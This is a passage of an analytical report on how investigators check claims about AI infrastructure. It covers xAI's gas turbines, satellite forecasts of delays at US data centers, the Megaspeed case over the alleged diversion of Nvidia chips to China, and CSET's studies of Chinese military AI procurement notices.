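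The permitted number was much harder to establish. FAS writes that xAI "was offered permits" for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which would make 35 a clear violation. This is doubtful, because xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it in July. Before then, the department held that temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year, and xAI said its units complied with the law. The law center argued that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, required permits from the start.

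In April, 20 turbines lacked a required permit if FAS was right, 35 if the law center was right, and none if the county was right. A photograph can't show which of them was right. The 15 turbines permitted in July also can't be used as the legal limit for a count made in April.

Images were more useful in a second dispute, about how many of the turbines were running. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were on and that the others were in storage. The law center released thermal images in which 33 appeared to be giving off heat. This is much closer to a true discrepancy, since both sides were describing the same machines during the same spring. One flight captures only a moment, and a hot turbine might have been running briefly for a test, but it is hard to explain why 18 more turbines than the mayor counted would be hot if they were in storage.

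After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows 12, which FAS takes as a sign that xAI was keeping to its limit of 15. The count covers one site on one day, and it doesn't show how much the turbines polluted or whether they had the right controls.

xAI was also developing a second site nearby. Colossus 2 gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, the civil rights organization NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed and operated 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without the required permits. If that is right, and the number in Memphis stayed at 12, xAI had 39 turbines in the area by the end of the year, more than the 35 that had caused the original complaint. An investigator who watched only the Memphis site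 would have seen a company reducing its use of turbines.

In February 2026 the news organization Floodlight published drone footage of the Southaven turbines, including thermal images. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented the images as confirmation that xAI was defying federal rules. Thermal footage is good evidence that a turbine is running, but as in Memphis, whether running it broke the rules depends on whether it needed a permit.

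The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026. In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case as a plaintiff and dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, October 24, 2026). By November 1 the court had also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). These decisions allow the case to continue but don't establish that xAI broke the law.

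### The 40% forecast

Ajman and Memphis are single sites, but the satellite analysis firm SynMax tried to assess the whole US data center industry, before most of the deadlines had arrived. In April 2026, the Financial Times published SynMax's estimate that nearly 40% of the US data center projects due that year were at risk of running more than three months late.

According to Tom's Hardware, SynMax searches satellite images for construction milestones, such as cleared land and foundations, and checks what it finds against company statements, permits and interviews with people on the ground. A project that is far from finished shortly before its deadline will probably miss it.

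In Shackelford County, Texas, Oracle is developing a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI, with delivery expected in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed that builders had cleared only six plots and begun construction on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, also linked to OpenAI, only one building was under construction.

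The companies denied being late. OpenAI said its program was "on schedule," Oracle said each of its data centers for OpenAI was "moving forward on time," and SB Energy, which is involved in the Milam project, said the same of that site. In the replies that Tom's Hardware quotes, no company disputed the number of buildings in the images or gave a date for a particular building.

A claim to be "on schedule" is hard to test when the schedule is private. If Oracle's plan called for one building at Shackelford in 2026 and nine later, Oracle could be on time even though SynMax was right about the state of the site. The public would still have been wrong to expect 1.4 gigawatts that year. Construction executives reported shortages of electricians and pipe fitters, which make delays more likely but don't show that these two projects were late.

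In its June report, SynMax measured delay by comparing construction progress with either the opening date a company had given investors or a date tracked by SynMax's partner, IIR Energy. A project could therefore count as delayed against an IIR date that the company had never promised. If SynMax used the same definition in April, its 40% can't be read as the share of projects that were about to miss a publicly promised date.

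SynMax has a commercial reason to find delays, because a striking headline is good advertising. But investors who buy its forecasts will notice if they are wrong, and its June report also found several projects ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters and described Google's timetable as conservative.

In the same report, SynMax expected more trouble later, because about 4.5 gigawatts of projects had slipped to late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, but many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not done so by June 2026. Comparing projects at the same distance from their deadlines is sensible, but it would be more convincing if SynMax had also said how many of the earlier group opened on time.

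Another firm, Sightline Climate, reached a similar conclusion about projects worldwide, estimating that up to half of those due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity planned for that year showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been delayed.

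That last figure is a useful baseline. Without satellite images, a forecaster could have assumed that 2026 would be like the year before and predicted that at least a quarter of its projects would be late. The two firms cover different regions and may count delays differently, so the gap between 25% and 40% doesn't measure how much the images added. The images are more useful for showing which projects are likely to be late. Sightline still expected 2026 to beat the previous year's record for new capacity, so widespread delays don't mean that the industry is shrinking.

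In December 2026 it was too early to check SynMax's forecast. A project due at the end of December will be more than three months late only if it has not opened by April 2027. In early December, only projects due before early September could have been that late. Outsiders would also need a list of the projects behind the 40%, but SynMax gives its project-by-project results only to clients. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), written in July, is also a forecast of possible delays, not a result.

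Public evidence about what has opened is patchy. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, which supports OpenAI's claim of "rapid progress" there but doesn't address SynMax's doubts about Shackelford and Milam.

The forecast for Shackelford is easier to test than the national percentage. SynMax expected at most one finished building by the end of 2026. If a high-resolution image from the first days of January 2027 showed two buildings with roofs on and cooling fans turning, SynMax would have been too pessimistic. One building or none would support its forecast and rule out delivery of the whole campus in 2026, though Oracle could still say it had kept to its own plan.

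### When the plan changes

Sometimes a site falls behind an announcement because the developer has decided to build something else. The UAE's five-gigawatt campus may be an example. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September 2026 that the country was quietly revising its plans because the Iran war had made it reconsider how and where to build critical infrastructure.

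Suppose that in a few years satellite images show two gigawatts on the original site. An analyst who had only those images and the 2025 announcement could not tell whether the UAE had lied, had badly misjudged what it could build, or had meant what it said and later changed course for a good reason.

A pause in construction can suggest that something has changed. In the same April 2025 statement that mentioned the steel at Ajman, Khazna promised to finish another data center, AUH8 in Abu Dhabi, in August 2026. OGN reports that work there stopped for a time and had resumed by April 2026, with completion now expected in October or November. An image taken during the stoppage would have shown an idle site, but not whether the cause was money, a new design or the war.

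Slower building can also be deliberate. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that Musk put a team of rocket engineers in charge of his data centers, and that their approach differs from the rush of two years earlier. An analyst who compared a new site with the record pace of the first Colossus could mistake this change in approach for a problem.

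Investigators can narrow down the explanation by establishing when the company changed its public date. Khazna replaced its original date for Ajman at least five months before the end of the promised quarter, which looks like a forecast that the company corrected, even if it did so quietly. A company that kept repeating a date after construction had fallen too far behind to meet it would be harder to excuse. If a developer announces in November that a campus without foundations will open in December, that forecast also gives a false picture of the work already done. A dated image can show that the deadline was impossible, but an investigator would usually need internal records or a witness to show that the company's managers knew this when they made the announcement.

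## Following AI chips from sale to use

Investigators use records of sale, shipment and lease to find out where a data hall's chips came from and whether the buyer was allowed to have them, since a photograph of the finished hall can't show either. A chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and each may leave a record.

### From designer to user

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. It sells most of its data center chips to distributors, server makers, cloud companies and regional partners, not to the organizations that will use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Server makers typically put eight chips in a server, or 72 in the newest kind of rack. Some do this work close to the buyers. Fortune (2025) described the Malaysian company NationGate as the only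 one in Southeast Asia that assembles Nvidia's GPUs into AI servers.

An importer brings the servers into a country and installs them in its own data center or in space it leases. The user may be in another country, since a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet.

| Company | Records it may leave | What they usually omit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Annual reports, lists of partners | Where the chips end up |
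| Server maker or distributor | Export declarations, serial numbers | Who will use the servers |
| Importer | Customs entries, company accounts | Where the servers go after they arrive |
| Data center owner | Leases, permits, power agreements | What a tenant has put in the space |
| Remote user | Deposits and payments in its accounts | What it uses the chips for |

Nvidia's accounts don't help much with tracing the last steps. Maher, in *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, notes that Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its customer's headquarters. If Nvidia sells chips to a Californian server maker, which ships them to Malaysia for a Chinese client, the sale counts as American. This is permissible, but it means Nvidia's reported sales to China can't show how much Chinese companies use its chips.

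Customs entries are more useful. Commercial databases sell them for some countries, and an entry may name the exporter and importer and give the date, value and description of the goods. A description such as "computer server" reveals little, but a model number can be enough to identify the chips inside. For example, trade data listed one shipment from the Taiwanese maker Gigabyte as G894-SD3-AAX7 servers. An analyst can look up which chips that model holds and how many, then multiply by the number of servers to get the total.

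Company registers show who owns or runs the importer. In some countries they also record charges, which are lenders' claims on a company's property. A charge can show who paid for the servers even when the lender owns no shares in the company.

### Smuggling, resale and rental

A Malaysian company that imports 1,000 servers with advanced Nvidia chips might smuggle them into China without a US license, sell them to another company that is allowed to own them, or keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. US rules allowed such rentals until November 2026, when the Commerce Department closed what critics called a loophole, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026).

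The customs entry would be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in what happens later, and a smuggler will try to leave no accurate record of that. Methods in recent American cases include misdescribing shipments, trading through shell companies, and taking the chips out of servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware.

A Chinese company's payment to a Malaysian chip importer is weak evidence of smuggling, because the payment is about as likely if the company is renting the chips lawfully. A record of the imported servers leaving Malaysia for Hong Kong is much stronger evidence. Even then, the investigator has to check the chip model and shipment date, because Nvidia has lawfully sold weaker chips to China, and the US later allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.

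News reports often blur the distinction between chips reaching Chinese companies and chips reaching China. A summary on EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies, but the headline above it says the chips "reach China". If the chips were in Malaysia, the summary could still be accurate, but the headline would be wrong.

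### The balance method

An investigator who can't follow individual chips can still compare totals:

- Chips unaccounted for = chips imported − (chips installed at known sites + chips resold, returned or in storage)

The number of chips at a site is usually secret, so investigators often estimate how many megawatts the imported chips would need and look for data centers with that much capacity.

The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to calculate that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, which relayed the findings, the hardware came to about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

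A Blackwell B200 draws about 1.2 kilowatts by itself, or 2.1 with its share of the server and other computing equipment. That gives a range for the whole stock:

- 136,000 chips × 1.2 kilowatts ≈ 163 MW
- 136,000 chips × 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 286 MW

The lower figure would be impossible if all the chips were B200s, because they need servers, which also draw power. But the older H100s and H200s need only about 1.5 kilowatts each with the same equipment. If half the chips were Blackwells and half were older, they would need about 245 MW. A planned project in Taiwan suggests that this is not too high. Hall reports that its roughly 7,000 GB300 chips, which are newer, would draw 16 MW, or 2.3 kilowatts each. Fortune (2025) puts a medium-size data center at 40 to 50 MW, so Megaspeed would have needed five or six.

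Bloomberg reported a gap between the imports and the capacity Megaspeed had declared. Figures for three Malaysian sites have since become public. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* gives the figure for one site, the capacity Megaspeed lost when Bridge Data Centres ended its contract. The figures for the other two come from internal Megaspeed records that Reuters described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

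| Owner of the site | Capacity | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | 68.4 MW | Megaspeed was a tenant until 2026 |
| YTL | 96 MW | Seven-year agreement, recorded in May 2025 |
| Computility | 100 MW | Proposed deal, with delivery in two phases during 2026 |

The Computility site can't have held any of the chips in November 2025, because it was not due until 2026. The YTL site may have been ready, but Reuters could not establish which of the agreements the parties had carried out. At an average of 1.8 kilowatts a chip, Bridge's 68.4 MW could run about 38,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving 98,000 without a known location. Adding YTL would reduce that number to about 45,000. At 1.2 kilowatts a chip, Bridge and YTL together could run all 136,000.

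The balance also leaves out sites whose size is unknown. Megaspeed had projects in Indonesia and Thailand, and its records include smaller Malaysian leases worth $122 million, $66 million and $53 million. An analyst could estimate the capacity covered by these leases using the rate in the YTL agreement, about $1.3 million per megawatt per year, but would first need to know how long each lease lasts.

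Even a large and certain gap would show only that the company's known sites could not run all its chips at once. The rest might be in China, at an undisclosed site, with a lawful buyer, or in storage until a building opens. A server can also appear twice in customs data if a company imports it into Malaysia and then moves it to Indonesia.

Large stocks of uninstalled chips seem to exist. After Commerce restricted remote rental in November 2026, CNBC found companies offering an unusually high number of Nvidia chips for sale, according to Deutscher. These included thousands of B300s, and the sellers had apparently intended the chips for data centers serving Chinese firms. A balance drawn up a month earlier could have listed many of those chips as missing when they were in a warehouse.

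A company can divert chips even if its imports match the data center capacity it leases. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to Supermicro, an American server maker, over an alleged plot to get servers with Nvidia chips into China illegally. The servers were worth at least $2.5 billion, according to the indictment. Maher describes the alleged use of "dummy" servers, which stood in the declared data center after the real ones had gone. An outsider comparing imports with leased megawatts would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors could detect the dummies by checking serial numbers or running the machines.

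The balance is a reasonable way to choose which company to inspect. It is more persuasive when an investigator repeats it over time, because a chip still unaccounted for a year after import is probably not waiting for a data center to be finished.

### The Megaspeed case in order

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the export controls. The newspaper also found that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had imported almost $2 billion of servers in the year to June 2025. That month, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to look into the allegations, according to EconoTimes.

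Bloomberg published its $4.6 billion figure in December. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes Megaspeed's denial, dated December 23. Megaspeed accused Bloomberg of "incorrect insinuations" and said that the Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites within six months without finding a violation.

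C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, examined the company's ownership. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), which C4ADS published in September, describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. This caution is justified because an ordinary rental business could also have Chinese ties.

In October 2025, The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped China evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

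The government gave its own chronology a few days after the resignation, before the board brought him back. In the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), the two departments said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang.

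The departments did not disclose what the agents found in June. Megaspeed says inspections cleared it, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". The government has not confirmed either statement, and its criminal investigation was still open. An inspection can also show only which machines were present on the day it took place.

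Nvidia's decision may not have cut Megaspeed off either. The records that Reuters reviewed include a July 2025 order by Speedmatrix for 249 systems with GB300 chips, priced at $804 million. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. Reuters could not tell whether Aivres delivered the systems. If it did, Nvidia's list did not prevent a sale by one of its own partners.

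### Why Commerce paused

There are two accounts of what happened to the Commerce investigation after June 2025. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the New York Times' account. In that account, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents on the case in August, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still worried that the contact had tainted the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause the investigation.

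YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that someone told the agents to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The Commerce Department has not said who gave that order.

The government's account includes no interference or pause. The two departments said only that Justice "took the lead role" after the June visit. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not identify any error.

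In both versions, the Justice Department took over, which is common when a case may lead to criminal charges. They differ on whether Nvidia's approach had anything to do with it. The order of events fits the New York Times' account but doesn't prove it. Customs records and company filings couldn't settle the question; that would take the emails or testimony from the people who wrote them.

As of November 11, 2026, neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed faced charges, according to EconoTimes. On November 23 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which bars them from buying American technology without a license. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes, did not say that any had occurred. In early December, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip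 contracts amid export probe* (2026), the attorney general said that prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang, but that statement did not clear Megaspeed.

Singapore's investigation has also been inconclusive. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' export restrictions, so its police may be investigating whether someone lied to a supplier rather than whether chips reached China.

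### What reporters added

The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed when the New York Times published its first article on the company, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about four months before the article. Commerce could also demand Nvidia's sales records, which reporters cannot do.

The reporters' main contribution was to inform people outside the investigation. Before October 2025, a landlord or lender dealing with Megaspeed might not have known that the company was under investigation. The reporters also published a figure for its imports, which let outsiders compare its purchases with its data centers. The departments released their chronology only after the press coverage, explaining that they don't normally comment on open investigations.

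It is harder to say whether the articles gave investigators anything new. The seven companies Commerce listed in November include Speedmatrix and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, both of which had appeared in published research months earlier. But Commerce could have learned about both companies from Nvidia's records or the June visit, and it has not said which evidence it used.

### A short seller's evidence

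The public research on Apex came from Culper Research, a short-selling investment firm that disclosed it would profit if Nvidia's share price fell. In a report of May 13, 2026, which Maher summarizes, Culper claimed that more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year still depended on Chinese demand, although Jensen Huang had told investors that the company's Chinese business had gone to zero.

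A firm in that position has a reason to select the most damaging facts and interpret them harshly. But it can't easily invent a document that anyone may order from a public register, and Culper's best evidence is of this kind. The argument runs as follows:

- Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later.
- Almost all of the increase was $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from an unnamed source, which Megaspeed passed on to its subsidiaries.
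- Speedmatrix, the largest subsidiary, added about $1.9 billion of equipment in 2024, nearly all of it servers.
- In June 2024 Speedmatrix had given Apex a charge over its equipment.
- Apex's own accounts show loans from companies in the Alibaba group, and later payments of more than $4.2 billion "for services to be performed".

Culper inferred that Alibaba had paid for most of the servers. Nvidia had said that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders", which could be true even if Culper was right, since a lender is not a shareholder.

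Reuters later found support for the inference in Megaspeed's internal records, which cover 110 agreements and transactions from 2024 and 2025. Two entries from March 2025 are for refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion. These came too late to be the deposits on the 2024 balance sheet, but they show the same company paying Megaspeed in the same way. The records also show that Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres, and that Apex signed an agreement for the same number of computing modules. Megaspeed may well have bought those servers to rent to Alibaba.

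Reuters put the total value of the entries at $13.3 billion. That sum includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it isn't the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. Subtracting the $4.6 billion of known imports from it would give a badly wrong figure for missing chips.

InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters report, adds another error in translation by describing the $2.12 billion entry as the return of a deposit, which reverses the direction of the money. The same article reports Alibaba's response to the blacklisting, which was that Apex has never broken American export rules.

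Apex could have made all these payments to rent chips lawfully in Malaysia. The filings support the claim that Chinese demand funded much of Megaspeed's hardware, but they don't show that the hardware went to China. Culper's 20% figure includes both smuggling and rentals of this kind, so it isn't an estimate of smuggling alone.

Other parts of the report are weaker. Culper suggests that a company called Novagate Cloud is Megaspeed's successor, partly because it registered in Malaysia two days after the US tightened its rules in April 2025. Culper also cites an unnamed source who said that Bridge Data Centres had dropped Megaspeed for installing dummy servers. Bridge declined to give a public reason. The accusation is weak evidence because its source is anonymous and Culper is an interested party.

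Culper's trade figures also need checking. Culper calculates that Aivres shipped Speedmatrix $4.0 billion of equipment between December 2024 and January 2026. C4ADS, working for CBS News, found that Aivres exported $3 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to the whole of Southeast Asia since 2024. The largest Aivres orders in the Reuters records add up to about $2.5 billion. C4ADS may have counted only shipments that named Nvidia chips, or one of the databases may contain duplicates. Until someone compares the entries line by line, the safest conclusion is that Aivres sold Speedmatrix billions of dollars' worth of servers.

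Culper's total for Speedmatrix's imports is $4.6 billion, the same as Bloomberg's for Megaspeed. The figures cover different periods, and Bloomberg's includes Indonesia, so the match is probably a coincidence and does not confirm either figure.

### A rack in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg published the most direct evidence so far that restricted chips had reached a Chinese site with ties to Megaspeed. A company called Shuoyao had offered a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data center as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The loan documents included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*).

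This is much better evidence than a balance of imports and megawatts. A serial number identifies one machine, a lender has reason to check that its collateral exists, and the warranty database belongs to neither the borrower nor the lender. A borrower could have copied a serial number from a rack elsewhere, but that would be fraud against the lender.

The evidence doesn't show who took the rack to China. The data center has links to Alice Huang, but Shuoyao described its relationship with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte may have sold the rack to a buyer who resold it several times. A rack of this type holds 72 chips, so even if it came from Megaspeed, it would account for about one in 1,900 of the chips the company imported.

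### Small cases and a large trade

C4ADS's other findings in *Covert Compute* are also small in scale. Kondi reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, from companies without credentials as Nvidia suppliers. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. The evidence came from Chinese government records, which investigators also use to study military purchases.

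C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments averaged $268,000. In Megaspeed's orders, a server with eight H100s cost about $245,000, so a typical shipment may have been a single server. If so, the 50 shipments contained only about 400 to 450 chips.

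Adding the 56 university chips brings C4ADS's count to about 500. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, so C4ADS documented less than 0.2% of even the lowest estimate. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The alleged Supermicro scheme alone was worth more than 160 times as much as everything C4ADS counted in these two searches. Those charges are allegations, and no official estimate covers the whole trade.

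The comparison is a little unfair to C4ADS, which was looking for routes and did not try to measure the total. Its work for CBS News shows how company records can reveal a suspicious deal without any customs data. Deutscher reports that RiCloud AI, a Californian partner of Nvidia, belongs to a company in Shenzhen and had agreed to lease $120 million of servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company. The whiskey company's profit the year before was $609,000. The mismatch between the lease and the profit gives an inspector a good reason to ask where the servers are, though it doesn't prove a crime.

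Kondi writes that the totals "almost certainly understate" the trade, because C4ADS searched only about six months of government records and counted only chips named in a document. She also argues that finding any cases in public records suggests a larger problem. This is plausible, since smugglers have good reason to avoid such records, but it gives no way to calculate the total. If C4ADS found one in ten smuggled chips, the 500 it counted would imply a trade of 5,000. If it found one in a thousand, they would imply 500,000, which is within Epoch AI's range.

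## Tracing military and government purchases through tender documents

Customs records can show a chip entering a country, but they rarely name the army unit or ministry that ends up with it. Tender documents often do, because a public buyer that wants bids has to explain what it needs. Even China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has posted thousands of these notices online, some of which name the chip it wants and the intended use. Most notices are posted before the purchase, so on their own they don't prove that the buyer got what it asked for.

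### From intention to use

A public purchase usually goes through five steps, and each tends to leave a different kind of document.

| Step | Typical document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Notice of procurement intent | The buyer was considering a purchase | Whether it went on to invite bids |
| Request | RFP, open tender, request for quotations | The buyer wanted this, on these terms | Whether anyone could supply it |
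| Award | Winning-bid notice, contract | The buyer chose a supplier, often at a stated price | Whether the supplier delivered |
| Delivery | Acceptance certificate, invoice, payment record | The buyer received or paid for something | Whether anyone switched it on |
| Use | Research paper, photograph, testimony | Someone operated it | When and how they got it |

Evidence of a later step in a purchase, such as delivery, usually implies the earlier ones, such as the award, but a request is weak evidence of use. Suppose that 60% of requests lead to an award, 80% of awards lead to delivery of the specified goods, and buyers use 90% of what they receive. Then 43% of requests end in use (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9). These rates are invented, and nobody outside the PLA knows the real ones. Delivery is probably less likely for a restricted chip than for an office printer, since the winning bidder may be unable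 to get the chip.

The label on a document can also mislead. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for the Georgetown research center CSET (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), uses "request for proposal" for several types of Chinese notice, including open tenders, requests for quotations and disclosures of procurement intent. Some of its "requests" therefore only disclose an intention to buy. A single project could also appear twice, once when a unit disclosed its plan and again when it invited bids.

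### How CSET selects the documents

An earlier CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, dealt with contract awards. Its authors picked out the AI-related notices as follows:

1. Software kept any notice containing a word from a list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network" or "face recognition".
2. A longer set of keywords classified each remaining notice as AI-related or not, based on the project's title.
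3. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, classified the same notice using a written definition.
4. If the keywords and the model agreed, the researchers accepted the result. If they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

GPT-4.1-mini then extracted the price, the bidders and the winner, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues selected requests in much the same way and had the model translate them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and went back to the Chinese text when analyzing relevant requests.

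Appendix B1 of the 2025 study describes this procedure but gives no error rate. McFaul and colleagues say they checked a sample of the model's work and found it accurate, but readers can't tell whether it was right 99% of the time or 90%.

Having a person review only the notices on which the keywords and the model disagree saves a lot of work, but it can't catch mistakes they share. Suppose 10,000 notices pass the first search and 7,000 are irrelevant to AI. The keywords wrongly accept 20% of those, or 1,400, and the model wrongly accepts 10%, or 700. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about 140 irrelevant notices. If the model's 700 are all among the keywords' 1,400, both will accept 700. If the procedure also finds all 3,000 relevant notices, irrelevant ones would make up about 4% of the final collection in the first case and 19% in the second.

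Some ordinary purchases are probably counted as AI, because both the keywords and the definition are broad. The first list includes *zizhu*, which the researchers translate as "autonomous". It also means "independent", and Chinese buyers often use it for technology developed in China. The keywords for titles include "server", "data" and "analysis". The model's definition covers hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, as well as "data collection, processing, or labeling". A tender for an ordinary Chinese-made server could therefore pass every test, although a separate list of non-AI keywords may remove some such tenders.

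The filter's breadth matters most for the totals, since readers could take "9,000 AI-related requests" to mean 9,000 requests for AI. Probasco and colleagues sensibly don't give totals for each technique or military task, because many requests involve several and others are too vague to classify. The filter affects their descriptions of particular requests much less, since a person could read each request and discard it if it was irrelevant.

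### What the totals can support

McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 different winners. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is a tiny fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. In a 2026 study of more than 9,000 requests from the same two years, Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapons system.

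Finding the share of requests that led to a contract would require matching each request to its award. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests wouldn't give a reliable rate, because some of the awards followed requests made before 2023, some requests from late 2024 led to awards in 2025, and the PLA may not publish both documents for every project.

The totals also leave out classified purchases, and the published contracts are probably not typical of the rest. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA advertises partly to reach companies that have not worked with it before. If it advertises the contracts it wants newcomers to compete for, newcomers will be overrepresented among the published winners. That would affect one of the main findings of the 2025 study, that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations with at least two contracts were "nontraditional vendors", meaning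 companies that reported no state ownership.

The classification method further exaggerates the share of nontraditional companies, because it counts a state-backed company as nontraditional if the company doesn't mention its owner. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, and that their collection may not represent all PLA purchases of AI.

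The study also makes a small arithmetic error. It reports that award notices rose 16%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but the increase is 20%. Readers can correct this because the study gives both counts, but they can't tell what caused the increase. The PLA may have bought more AI, published more of its notices, or started putting fashionable terms in the notices' titles.

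An error in the counts themselves would be much harder to find. McFaul and colleagues published their keywords and definition, so another group could apply a similar method to other documents, but it could not easily obtain the same ones. Probasco and colleagues explain that they omit references to individual documents because the material is sensitive, and that the requests are no longer online. They invite readers with questions to contact them.

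The sensitivity is a fair reason for caution, but readers then have to trust CSET that a quoted tender exists and is translated correctly. CSET could reduce this problem without releasing its archive by letting an outside group check a random sample and publish the error rate.

### Does China's military want American chips?

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the People's Liberation Army "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build its military.

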